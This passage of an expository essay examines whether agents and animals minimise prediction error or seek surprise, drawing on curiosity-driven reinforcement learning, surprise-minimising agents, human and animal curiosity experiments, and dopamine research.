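Suppose a robot walks from a hall into a kitchen and then to a charging socket, where it receives a reward of 1. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 1, and let every value start at zero. On the first walk, the only error comes at the socket, where δ is 1, and the kitchen's value rises to 1. On the second walk, stepping from the hall into the kitchen produces an error of 0.9, because the kitchen's value is now 1, and the hall's value rises to 0.9. From the third walk onwards there are no errors, but the robot keeps going to the socket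 because the reward is there.

Almost any agent that learns, whatever its values, will repeat what works once it knows its environment, so it will spend its time in states it can predict. Someone who started watching the robot on the third walk might therefore conclude that it likes predictable surroundings, an inference Demski warned against.

The policy, the part of the agent that chooses actions, learns to increase reward. In many algorithms δ helps to train it too, but its sign matters. An action becomes more likely if a positive error follows it and less likely if a negative one does. The policy therefore shifts towards actions that turn out better than the agent expected, even when the agent predicted their outcomes badly.

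An example with three levers shows how much the two aims can differ. The table lists the rewards from each lever, the value an agent learns for it, and the errors that remain after learning.

| Lever | Payment | Learned value | Remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 1 | 1 | None |
| B | 10 half the time, otherwise 0 | 5 | +5 or −5 |
| C | Always 0 | 0 | None |

An agent that maximises reward pulls B. An agent that minimised its reward-prediction error would avoid B and be indifferent between A and C, although A pays and C doesn't. An agent that minimised sensory prediction error would do the same if it could see the coins drop, since A and C would then have a surprisal of zero and each pull of B would have a surprisal of 0.69.

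Learning to maximise reward can make the errors larger. While the agent pulls levers at random, it expects 2 coins from a pull and is wrong by 2.7 on average. B pays more than 2 coins on average, so the policy shifts towards B. Once the agent pulls only B, it expects 5 coins and is wrong by 5 every time.

A fixed, optimistic prediction would restore the sensible choice, B. An agent that always predicts 10 coins is wrong by 9 if it pulls A, by 10 if it pulls C, and by only 5 on average if it pulls B. But someone has to choose the prediction of 10, and an agent that always predicts zero would always pull C.

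### Paying agents to be surprised

The bonus for unpredictable states that Demski cited against Worley is most useful when rewards are rare. An agent whose first reward is at the exit of a maze has no reward to learn from until it gets there, and it may never get there by moving at random. The bonus rewards it for exploring from the start. An agent penalised for prediction errors may still explore, to make fewer of them later, but Demski pointed out that it has less reason to explore than an agent rewarded for them.

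*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the best-known agents of this kind. One network, the forward model, predicts what the agent will observe after each action, and training reduces its error. The policy receives that same error as a reward. If the forward model had to predict every pixel, the agent might watch leaves move in a breeze indefinitely. So a second network learns to infer which action the agent took between two successive images. The forward model then predicts only the features the second network uses, which leaves out most of what the agent neither affects nor needs to know about.

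They tested the agent in a nine-room maze from the shooting game Doom, with a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. From a starting room 270 steps away, an ordinary agent never learned to reach the vest and the curious agent always did. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in 66% of its runs, though this figure is rough because each method had only three runs. They also trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* without any reward from the game. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies on the way, probably because an agent that dies early keeps seeing the same few scenes. It couldn't get past a pit that required a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

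Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, went much further. They trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and removed even the signal that a game had ended. The reward was the surprisal of each new observation, the quantity that Friston's agents are supposed to keep low. In 75% of the Atari games, the better version of the agent scored higher than random play. In *Breakout*, where the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, the pattern of bricks gets more complicated as the score rises, and losing brings back the familiar full wall, so an agent can find more surprise by playing well. In *Pong*, an agent that controlled both sides kept up rallies so long that they broke the software running the game.

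These results support Demski's claim that a taste for surprise can be useful, but games are a favourable place to test it. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers lay out their games so that a player who does well keeps meeting new things. Where the score had little to do with novelty, as in *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent could do worse than random play. When Burda and colleagues added curiosity, with a weight of 0.01, to the games' own rewards, the score improved in four games out of five. So the engineering evidence favours adding a modest bonus for surprise to a reward for something else.

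### The noisy television

Prediction error can be high because the agent has seen too few examples, the outcome is random, the model is too simple or lacks necessary information, or its training has got stuck. Only the first is a good reason to explore. An agent rewarded for every kind of error should keep watching a television showing static indefinitely, because static never becomes predictable.

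Burda and colleagues tested this thought experiment by putting a television in a maze and giving the agents an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although with enough training the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. The feature-learning trick didn't protect them. It had worked for Pathak and colleagues when white noise filled 40% of the agent's view, because the agent had no influence over the noise. But as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains, an agent that can change the channel can cause the unpredictable changes itself.

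Agents can fall into the same trap without a television. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, trained agents on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the player's last action at random. An agent given a bonus for errors in predicting what would happen next learned to step back and forth between two rooms, because near the doorway it could never tell which room it would be in a moment later. It scored 400 points, while an agent with no bonus scored 2,497.

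Their remedy was to give the agent something else to predict. A second network with random, fixed weights turns each image into a list of numbers, and the agent gets a bonus for failing to predict those numbers. The same image always produces the same numbers, so the error falls as the scene becomes familiar, however random the game is. This agent scored 8,152, well above the human average of 4,753. (The bonus may deserve only part of the credit. When *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) compared several bonuses using the same learning algorithm, an older one based on how often the agent had seen similar screens did as well as the newer ones.)

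Agents with a simple curiosity bonus have continued to do badly in environments that contain a television. *Prioritized Generative Replay* (2024) reports tests in 3D mazes with a television, where an ordinary agent scored 7.3 and the same agent with a curiosity bonus scored 5.6. In a second set of tests, the scores were 4.1 and 2.8. The results varied a lot between runs, so the size of the harm is uncertain, but there is no sign that the bonus helped.

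Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who proposed rewarding agents for prediction error in the early 1990s, soon proposed a better reward as well. If e is the size of the error, and θ stands for the agent's model before it learns from an observation and θ′ for the model afterwards, the reward is

e(θ) − e(θ′)

The agent now gets rewarded for learning progress, measured as the fall in its prediction error. Its error on static stays at about 7, so watching static brings no reward. If its error on a new puzzle falls from 7 to 5, it gets a reward of 2. The rewards stop once it has mastered the puzzle.

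Measuring progress is hard, as Bhaskara and Wang (2026) show in *Curiosity-Critic*. Their agents moved around a grid of 900 cells. In one half, each cell had a fixed picture of 200 black or white pixels, while in the other, every visit produced a new random picture. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured how well each agent's model predicted the learnable half.

| What the agent got rewarded for | Final error in the learnable half |
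|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Fall in error after one training step | 2.94 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 2.35 |
| Error above the estimated minimum | 1.86 |

A model that guessed grey for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for its errors had learned nothing useful. It had stopped visiting the learnable half within a few thousand steps. The agent given Schmidhuber's reward did far better, but still worse than one that moved at random, which is a strong baseline on a grid with no internal walls. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to noise, because comparing the error before and after one step gives a poor estimate of how much is left to learn. In their method, a separate network estimates how much error will remain in each place however long the agent trains, and the agent is rewarded only for error above that level.

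Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, propose a related solution. A second network estimates the error expected from the previous version of the model, and the reward is that estimate minus the current error. They tested it on a simulated car in a valley, measuring the share of possible positions and speeds the agent reached. Without added noise, the agent rewarded for learning progress covered 76.5% of them, and one using Pathak's kind of curiosity covered 90.9%. When they added an action that replaced what the agent saw with random numbers, the learning-progress agent's coverage fell to 67.0% and the curiosity agent's to 12.8%.

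So the curiosity agents of 2017 and 2018 are no longer good examples of how to make an agent explore. The methods that Hou and colleagues compare include rewarding learning progress, rewarding disagreement between several models, subtracting an estimate of the noise, and rewarding distance from places the agent has recently visited. Demski's argument therefore needs a small amendment, because unpredictability is worth seeking only when the agent can learn from it. Demski more or less allowed for this by suggesting that human curiosity follows the rate at which errors change, not their size.

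An agent rewarded for learning progress has to find large errors before it can earn anything by reducing them. If its error in one place falls from 7 to 1, it earns 6, and it earns nothing in a dark room where its error was zero all along. A proponent of error minimisation might welcome the amendment because it rewards falling errors, but the agent moves on once it has understood a place, whereas one that minimised error would stay.

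This evidence fits active inference better than it fits plain error minimisation. Hou and colleagues prove that, if the noise is Gaussian and some further conditions hold, their reward is zero exactly when the model has gained no information. Their reward is therefore similar to the information term in expected free energy, which is also zero when an agent watches static it already knows to be random. The engineers' experience supports including such a term, but not the claim that the term comes from a drive to avoid surprise.

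### Worlds that won't keep still

The best evidence on the other side comes from Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*. They rewarded agents for avoiding surprise. Their agent keeps a statistical model of the states it has met so far in the current episode, and its reward for reaching a new state s is

r = log p(s)

This is the surprisal with its sign reversed.

Such an agent can't make *Tetris* predictable by sitting still, because blocks keep falling and form a tall, irregular pile that looks different every time. Clearing rows and keeping the board low gives the most repeatable results. After training, the agent played almost perfectly and stopped losing, although it had no access to the score. In scenes from Doom it learned to dodge fireballs, and in a simulated two-legged body it learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. Curious agents did badly in the same tests. They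 built ever more varied piles of blocks, and they threw the body off the cliff because there are many different ways to fall.

Berseth and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the world is stable. In a stable world, such as an empty maze, little changes unless the agent does something purposeful. An agent that avoids surprise can therefore stay where it is, while one that seeks surprise has to learn to get around. In an unstable world, novelty arrives whatever the agent does, so the agent has to learn how to keep order if it is to avoid surprise. If it seeks surprise, it can just watch things go wrong.

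They also propose a way to measure how unstable an environment is. It involves training one agent to seek novelty and another to avoid surprise, then comparing how varied their states are with those of an agent that acts at random. A negative score means that avoiding surprise has a larger effect than seeking novelty, as expected in an unstable world. *Tetris* scores −10.4 and *Space Invaders* −8.3, while *Gravitar* scores 4.3 and *Berzerk* 14.3. They expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games, which is reasonable, since they chose their own test environments for being unstable.

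Avoiding surprise wasn't always enough, even in unstable worlds. In one maze, enemies chased the agent, and it could escape them only by finding a safe room behind doors that moved between episodes. The agent didn't explore enough to find the room until Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. It then learned to accept more surprise early on so that it would face much less later. This is a working example of Seth and colleagues' reply to the dark room problem. The reply works here because staying put isn't safe in this maze, unlike in the Homeostatic Room, and because the agent had a separate incentive to explore while learning.

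The agents also benefited from good starting points. A game of *Tetris* begins with an empty board, and the simulated body begins one of the tests on top of its pedestal, so an agent that keeps its situation familiar also keeps it good. An agent that began life hungry and stayed hungry for a week would find hunger familiar. Berseth and colleagues show something similar by filling the agent's memory with boards of their choosing before it starts to play. If those boards have a checkerboard pattern, the agent tries to build a checkerboard. This is useful for getting an agent to imitate an example, but it means the same drive will serve whatever goal the designer puts into the agent's memory, as with Friston's car.

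A small penalty for surprise can be useful when added to another reward. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) describes an agent that sets energy prices. Adding a surprise-avoiding reward with a weight of 0.12 made people's simulated energy use more consistent. The designers already wanted stability, and the main reward still dealt with the cost of the energy.

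An agent that has to live in both kinds of world needs to know when to seek surprise and when to avoid it. Researchers have since built agents that switch between the two. This is probably closer to what an animal needs than either drive alone, since the same animal may have to explore a new valley in the morning and keep a nest in order at night. But the rule for switching must come from something other than the drive to avoid surprise, because that drive alone would never lead an agent to seek surprise.

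### Being corrected by errors and wanting fewer of them

Prediction errors train many of these agents, but a system shaped by errors does not necessarily try to avoid them. Pathak's agent is a clear example. A single formula describes all of its training, and the forward model's error appears in it twice, with opposite signs. Training changes the weights of the forward model to lower the error and the weights of the policy to raise it. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) describes a later agent with the same arrangement, in which one prediction loss trains both the world model and the policy that seeks out surprises.

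An agent with a world model needn't have any preference about its prediction errors. In the lever example, a good model predicts that B will pay 10 coins half the time, and no further training can improve on that. A planner that uses the model to maximise reward will still pull B, and the model will be wrong about the next payment as often as before. Engineers want the model to be accurate because an inaccurate one leads to bad plans.

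The same point applies to language models, which have no planner. During its initial training, a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text, and its loss is the surprisal of the token that actually comes next. It can lower the loss only by predicting better, since it can't change the text. When someone later uses the model to write, it usually picks each token with roughly the probability it has learned. A system that aimed at low surprisal would do better to write the same word over and over, because after a few hundred repetitions the next word is almost certain. Developers usually then train the model by reinforcement learning, which may well give it something like aims, but those aims depend on what the developers reward.

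Demski points out that correcting each prediction doesn't train a system to make later ones easier. This follows from the usual method of correction, gradient descent, which changes each weight in the direction that would have made the last error smaller. The calculation treats the input as given, so it leaves out any influence today's prediction has on what the system will observe tomorrow.

A forecast that affects what it forecasts shows how this differs from aiming for low error. Imagine a system that publishes the probability of a run on a bank. If it publishes a figure below 30%, depositors stay calm and the true chance of a run is 5%. Otherwise they get nervous and the true chance is 60%. A system that starts at 50% will see runs 60% of the time, and correction will raise its forecast to 60% and keep it there. A system that aimed for low error would publish 5%. That forecast would also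 match the true chance of a run, and the average surprisal would be 0.20 instead of 0.67.

The commenter who gave the "Happy Birthday" example accepted that a predictor wouldn't act to make its future inputs easier to predict. But he suspected that one trained on long sequences might still tend to make the future conform to what it had already predicted. The bank example partly supports this. The system's final forecast helps bring about what it predicts, and an observer might think the system likes bank runs. But the forecast reaches 60% only because correction stops there, and it would have settled at 5% if it had started at 20%. If a predictor controlled a body, such self-confirmation might keep a habit going, but it wouldn't favour habits that led to fewer errors.

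Demski's argument depends on how the training works. Berseth and colleagues trained a policy to minimise total surprise over an episode, and their agents learned to arrange their surroundings so that later inputs were easier to predict. Demski had said this would take a reinforcement learner penalised for its prediction error, as theirs was. Selection among whole systems could have a similar effect without any reward signal. If a bank tried out a hundred forecasting systems, some starting at 20% and others at 50%, and kept those with the lowest error after ten years, it would keep the ones that happened to start low.

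## Do animals and people avoid surprise or seek it?

No one specified a reward function for animals or people, so researchers have to give them a choice between more and less surprise and observe which they choose.

A creature might be motivated in at least three ways. It might keep its prediction error as low as possible at each moment. It might accept errors now to make fewer over its whole life. Or it might value learning for its own sake. The last two motives both lead to exploration, so the experiments that best tell them apart offer information the creature cannot use.

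### Nothing to do

In the early 1950s, Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University built something close to the dark room. The lab paid 22 male students $20 a day to lie on a comfortable bed in a small, lit room. They wore goggles that let in light but no shapes, and gloves and cardboard cuffs that limited what they could feel, while a steady hum masked most sounds. They got up only to eat and use the toilet. Most quit within two or three days.

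A student who cared only about low error would have stayed and collected the money. Lifetime error doesn't explain the result well either, because a student who stuck it out for a week would have gone home knowing about as much as before. A liking for learning does better, but it isn't the whole story. Hebb reported that students could ask for a recorded talk on the dangers of alcohol, meant for six-year-olds, and that a student might ask for it 15 to 20 times in 30 hours. Nobody is still learning from such a talk by the fifteenth playing. The students seem to have wanted something to hear more than something to know. (A proponent could say that people have a fixed expectation of varied input, as Friston said about dark rooms.)

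In *Just think* (2014), by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues, 55 undergraduates felt a mild electric shock and said whether they would pay to avoid another. Each then spent 15 minutes alone in a bare room with nothing to do but think or press a button that repeated the shock. Of the 42 who had said they would pay to avoid it, 18 pressed the button at least once. Someone avoiding prediction error would have left the button alone, and there was little to learn from pressing it because they had all felt the shock before.

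Wilson's group concluded that many people find their own thoughts so unpleasant that they prefer a shock. In *Is thinking really aversive?*, Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) went back to the data and disagreed. On average, participants had found the thinking somewhat enjoyable. The people who would have paid to avoid the shock rated it 4.12 on a nine-point scale on which 5 was neutral, which suggests it was only mildly unpleasant. Of the 18 who pressed the button, 14 said they were curious about the shock or its effects, while only four mentioned boredom. In a reply, *Would you fund this movie?*, Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) wrote that they too had expected people to enjoy thinking, and were surprised at how little participants enjoyed it.

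In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) ran four further experiments with 254 people, and adjusted the shock until each person found it slightly painful. In one experiment, four buttons gave the familiar shock, a weaker one, a stronger one, or one of random strength, and 62 of 70 people (89%) shocked themselves. In another, participants tried every button beforehand, and 47 of 59 (80%) shocked themselves. Eder and colleagues take the lower rate as a sign that trying the buttons had satisfied some of the participants' curiosity.

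That evidence is weaker than it looks. The statistical test treated the 89% as exact. If one allows for chance in both groups, a drop this large would occur about one time in ten even if trying the buttons made no difference. The people who had tried the buttons also pressed more often, with a median of 22 shocks compared with 10 in the other group.

The other experiments are better evidence for curiosity. In one, people could have distracted themselves with a button that did nothing, but 30 of 34 still shocked themselves. In another, helping people think of pleasant topics made no clear difference. In both, people pressed most in the first few minutes, whereas boredom should have taken a while to build up.

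### Where infants and monkeys look

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) studied when infants choose to stop looking at something. They showed 42 infants, aged seven and eight months, animated boxes that opened repeatedly, and recorded when each infant looked away. The probability that a toy was inside varied from box to box. The researchers used a simple statistical model, updated after each opening, to calculate the surprisal of the next one.

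The infants were least likely to look away when an event's surprisal was about 1.25 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 42%. They were more likely to look away from less probable events, as they would if they avoided error, but also from more probable ones, as they would if they sought it. The effect was small and only just significant, but it was much larger in a second experiment with 30 infants and three boxes.

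A liking for learning doesn't explain the whole curve. Suppose the toy has appeared ten times in a row. The model now gives an empty box a probability of 1 in 12. If the next box is empty, the model's estimate of how often the toy appears falls from 92% to 85%, whereas an eleventh appearance would hardly change it. So an infant that looked wherever there was most to learn should keep watching when the box is empty. Kidd and colleagues suggest that very improbable events either take too much effort to encode or are a sign that the sequence has no pattern worth learning. Real environments contain plenty of such sequences. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* gives the example of raindrops, which could hold a child's attention indefinitely if children cared only about surprise.

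Macaques behave similarly. Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022), in *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, showed five of them much the same displays and gave them a drop of water every second and a half wherever they looked. The monkeys were quickest to look at moderately surprising events, and more likely to look away from very predictable or very surprising ones. This last tendency was much clearer for predictable events than for very surprising ones.

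Demski thought that adults' eye movements were also a problem for the theory, since people seem to look at the most surprising parts of an image. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi found good evidence for something like this. When people watched television and video games, 72% of their gaze shifts went to places that were more surprising than average. However, Itti and Baldi measured how much each part of the image should change a viewer's beliefs, which is information gain, not surprisal. Static soon stops being surprising by their measure, so the result is better evidence that people seek information than that they seek prediction error. The viewers also had nothing to do but watch, whereas someone making tea mostly looks at the kettle and the cup.

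The evidence from young children looking at whole scenes is less consistent. In *Edge structure influences infants’ and toddlers’ engagement with natural scenes*, the number of edges in a scene, a rough measure of its complexity, affected looking time in older infants but not in younger infants or toddlers.

### Wanting to know early

Some animals want information they can't use. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, found that macaques waiting for water tried to find out early how much they would get, although knowing didn't increase the amount. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes how the researchers later offered monkeys three targets. The first always led to a cue that revealed the size of the reward, the second did so half the time, and the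 third always led to an ambiguous cue. The monkeys strongly preferred the first target to the second, and the second to the third.

This looks like curiosity, but it is a poor test of whether animals avoid surprise. Suppose large and small rewards are equally likely. The informative cue then has a surprisal of 0.69, and the water that follows it has none. The ambiguous cue has no surprisal, and the water that follows has 0.69. The total is the same, and so is the total information, because the monkey finds out either way. An animal that minimised its error at each moment should put the surprise off, so the result does count against that hypothesis. But a concern for lifetime error predicts indifference, and so does a liking for information, unless the animal likes to have it sooner. (Monkeys and starlings apparently do.)

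*To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews similar experiments on many species. Pigeons and starlings choose the informative option even when it yields a fifth as much reward as the alternative. The birds seem to give up reward for information they cannot use, but a preference for predictability could also explain their choice. Suppose the informative option gives a reward one time in ten, and the other option one time in two. The average surprisal of the outcome is 0.33 for the informative option and 0.69 for the other, so the informative option is more predictable.

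Pigeons show little interest in cues that clearly announce only bad outcomes, although these cues reduce uncertainty as much as cues for good outcomes do. This suggests an explanation other than reducing uncertainty. Perhaps a cue that regularly comes before food becomes attractive in itself, and the birds choose the informative option because it sometimes shows them that cue. Ajuwon and colleagues don't think this can be the whole explanation, because rats prefer the informative option even when no distinct signal announces the food, and goldfish don't prefer the informative option even though they can also learn to associate a cue with food.

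### Choosing what to learn

A more direct test is to let people choose what to practise. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people played an online game about four families of monsters. On each of 250 turns, a player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right. Three families' tastes followed rules that differed in difficulty, and the fourth family's tastes were random. The researchers told about half the players to learn as much as they could about every family before a test, and the others to choose as they liked. Everyone received one dollar regardless of how well they did.

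| Family | Share of turns, told to learn | Share of turns, free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest rule | 21% | 33% |
| Middle rule | 19% | 21% |
| Hardest rule | 23% | 22% |
| Random | 37% | 23% |

A player who wanted to make few errors should have stayed with the easiest family. Time spent on the other families wouldn't have reduced later errors, because nobody was going to meet the monsters again. The players who were free to choose did lean towards the easiest family, which is some evidence that they preferred predictability. But they spent two thirds of their turns on the other families, and 52 of the 186 learned all three rules without being asked to. A liking for learning explains these choices better than a wish to avoid errors.

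The players who were going to be tested spent more time on the random family than on any other. Like the agents in front of the noisy television, they kept returning to something they couldn't learn. Their mistake was reasonable, because a random family looks much like one with a difficult rule.

Ten and colleagues then asked what had guided each player's choices. They gave every family a score,

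U = w₁ × PC + w₂ × LP

where PC is the share of correct guesses over the last 15 turns with that family, LP is the learning progress over those turns, and the weights differ from player to player. For more than 70% of players, this formula fitted better than one with only PC or only LP. But the average weight on progress was just 0.08 in one group and 0.06 in the other, while individual weights typically differed from the average by about 0.6. So the model shows that progress affects what people choose, but not that most people seek it. Those who did seek it learned more. About 64% of the players who mainly followed progress mastered all three rules, compared with 35% of those who mainly followed difficulty.

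Later studies found broadly similar results. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 children guessed where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. The children tended to pick characters that were newer to them and offered more learning progress. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues) reports a similar experiment, in which people stayed with a sequence of events for longer when they were making more progress with it.

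Researchers still disagree about what counts as learning progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, propose measuring it by the size of the change in error, whether the error is falling or rising. A creature that sought progress in this sense would not be heading towards low error, as it would be if it sought only falling error. Chartouny and colleagues think new experiments are needed to tell such interpretations apart.

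Curiosity also seems to work more like an appetite than an investment. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reports that people are no less curious when they expect an answer to take more effort. If they were weighing the benefit of better predictions against the effort of getting them, the extra effort should make them less curious. Effort may still stop people from acting on their curiosity.

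### Familiar songs and uncertain shocks

People don't spend all their time learning. They take the same route to work, order the same lunch and replay familiar songs. The simplest explanation is that they like the songs and that the lunch was good the first time. A wish for low prediction error would also explain these habits, but it wouldn't explain why nobody plays a dial tone for pleasure, since a dial tone is at least as predictable as a familiar song.

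Familiarity may still be attractive in itself. Kidd and colleagues describe a common finding that infants at first prefer a familiar object to a new one, then quickly tire of it and prefer the new one. The initial preference could be for predictability, but it could equally arise because the infants haven't finished learning about the familiar object.

Predictability seems to matter more when something bad might happen. In 1973, Pietro Badia and his colleagues let rats choose between shocks that followed a signal and shocks that came without warning. The rats chose the signalled shocks even when these were several times longer. With signalled shocks, the rats could tell they were safe when there was no signal, so they could relax. The signal may not have reduced their total surprise, though, because they couldn't predict when it would come.

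With mild shocks, people sometimes choose uncertainty instead. Eder and colleagues describe an experiment in which people passing the time clicked more often on trick pens that might shock them than on pens that certainly would or certainly wouldn't. A wish to resolve uncertainty could explain both this and the rats' behaviour, since clicking a pen shows whether it gives a shock, and a signal shows whether a shock is coming. However, people in Eder and colleagues' own experiment didn't prefer the button that gave a shock of random strength, so the attraction of uncertain shocks may depend on the details of the experiment.

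### A nice surprise?

Clark (2017), in *A nice surprise?*, takes the appetite for novelty seriously and starts by distinguishing surprisal from felt surprise. A woman who loves thrillers, for example, can enjoy being shocked by a twist while the evening as a whole goes as she expected, so her felt surprise needn't mean that her model of her life has failed.

This distinction explains why she doesn't avoid thrillers, but not why she wants to see a new one. Suppose she is 95% sure that the film will have a twist, and thinks ten different twists are equally likely. Whichever of them she sees will have a surprisal of about 2.35 nats. A thriller she already knew would also give her a twist, but with a surprisal near zero.

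Clark agrees that more is needed, but doesn't think we should replace low error with some other quantity, such as learning progress, because any goal of this kind can be met trivially. An agent that wanted its errors to keep falling could spend its life in a dark room with a computer that supplied endless puzzles, each just hard enough to allow some improvement. This is a good argument against treating either learning progress or low error as a complete account of motivation.

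Clark's own explanation is that culture keeps giving the same error-minimising brain new things to predict, because people keep producing new music, theories and games. A pianist gets better at predicting melodies, but other musicians keep writing ones she can't predict yet. Clark thinks this cultural history explains most of what is distinctive about the modern mind.

It explains why there is so much novelty around, but not why people take an interest in it, since someone who disliked errors could ignore the new music. Seven-month-old infants and macaques also prefer a moderate amount of surprise, and their preference owes little to culture. Clark accepts that the infants' preference may be innate, and argues that the pressure to reduce error over long periods favours this kind of exploration. But then low error at most explains why infants have the preference, as with the terminally ill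 patient's taste for new places.

Demski objects to this sort of defence because a theory can be consistent with curiosity without predicting it. A creature might look at surprising things now to make fewer errors later, but the theory doesn't help anyone work out where it will look. Demski compared this to explaining why people earn money. Someone who ultimately wanted as little money as possible might still need to earn some to survive long enough to do without it, but nobody who watched people going to work would conclude that they wanted to have as little as possible.

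Demski also made up an opposite theory, that people act to *maximise* prediction error, using a model that treats food and sex as much less probable than they really are. On this theory, people seek food and sex because finding them is so surprising, and they also play, explore and look at the odd parts of a picture. Demski didn't particularly believe this, but thought it fitted human behaviour better than the original theory. It does fit the trick pens and the monkeys' boredom with predictable events. It fits less well with rats that accept longer shocks to get a warning, and with infants who look away when events become too improbable.

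## What do dopamine and bodily needs show about the source of value?

An animal's behaviour often doesn't show what it wants, because several motives can lead to the same choice. Neuroscientists can also record the brain signals behind a choice, and much of this work concerns dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release into regions involved in movement and motivation. These neurons seem to signal a prediction error, mainly about reward. This may appear to support predictive processing, but we still need to know what makes something rewarding.

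### Bursts and pauses

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) discusses recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a monkey got fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing rate fell well below normal at the moment when the juice should have come.

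This is how a reward-prediction error should behave. If the juice is worth 1 and we ignore discounting, unexpected juice produces an error of +1. Once the monkey has learned what the light means, the light produces the +1 instead, because the monkey doesn't know when it will come on. The juice that follows then produces no error, but if the juice doesn't come, the error is −1.

If dopamine neurons signalled surprisal, they should fire more when a trained monkey's juice fails to arrive, because its absence is very surprising. Instead, they fire less. Animals also don't seem to avoid positive reward-prediction errors. Schultz and colleagues mention rats that press a bar to stimulate pathways associated with dopamine neurons, and often choose this over food and sex. A rat that wanted to keep its reward-prediction errors small should not press the bar.

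The model takes the reward as given. Schultz and colleagues list what a brain would need to compute the error, starting with a measure of how rewarding an event is. They add that this measure can depend on the animal's internal state, so the same food may be worth more on one day than on another.

### Errors about flavours and movements

In early recordings, dopamine neurons responded to new objects as well as to reward, though usually only the first few times the objects appeared. In 2017, Takahashi and colleagues reported an experiment with rats that liked chocolate and vanilla milk about equally. When the researchers switched the flavour without changing the amount, dopamine neurons responded, although the rats were no better or worse off. So at least some dopamine neurons seem to signal sensory prediction errors.

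Greenstreet and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on a sound, and measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum. The dopamine signalled a prediction error about actions, reflecting how unexpected the mouse's movement was given the sound rather than how much reward the movement brought. This signal strengthened whichever response the mouse kept making to that sound.

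These findings support the claim that brains learn from many kinds of prediction error, but not the claim that minimising prediction error is the basic principle of motivation. If a mouse kept going the wrong way, the action error would strengthen the wrong response, much as the diner in the Italian village learned to want spaghetti by ordering it. Greenstreet and colleagues concluded that the action error can't produce reward-guided learning alone. It works alongside a reward-prediction error, which initially gets the mouse to repeat the right response.

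### Confidence in a plan

Proponents of active inference interpret the bursts and pauses differently. *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference* (FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston, 2015) starts from two findings that seem to conflict. Briefly stimulating dopamine neurons is enough to make an animal prefer an option, which suggests that dopamine teaches animals what is rewarding. If so, animals with very little dopamine should be bad at learning, but a lot of evidence suggests that losing it mainly impairs performance and leaves learning intact.

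They propose that dopamine encodes the precision of the animal's beliefs about its plans, which is roughly how confident it is that it can get what it prefers. In their model, the probability of choosing a plan is proportional to exp(γQ), where γ is the precision and Q is higher when the plan's likely outcomes are closer to the preferred ones. If Q is 1 higher for one lever than for the other, the animal chooses the better lever 98% of the time when γ is 4, 73% when it is 1, and 56% when it is 0.25. An animal with little dopamine might therefore know which lever is better and still often choose the worse one.

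The precision itself depends on how well the animal expects to do:

γ = α / (β + D)

Here D measures how far the outcomes the agent expects are from the ones it prefers, and α and β are constants. Suppose α is 4, β is 1, and the light in the monkey experiment lowers D from 1 to 0. Precision rises from 2 to 4 when the light comes on, stays there if the juice arrives, and falls if it doesn't. This matches the recordings if a burst reflects a rise in precision and a pause reflects a fall. Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2015), in *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes*, hope the same idea will explain why researchers have linked dopamine to novelty and salience.

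The accounts differ more clearly about the effects of interfering with dopamine. If dopamine carries the error that drives learning, removing it should prevent learning, but if it carries confidence (precision), removing it should make choices more random. When FitzGerald and colleagues lowered their simulated agent's precision, it kept learning but performed worse. When they held precision artificially high, the agent became so optimistic that it misperceived the outcomes of its choices, and so learned to prefer an option. On the reward-error account, stimulation can raise the value of an action without making the animal misperceive anything. One possible test is whether a stimulated animal acts as if it had already been fed.

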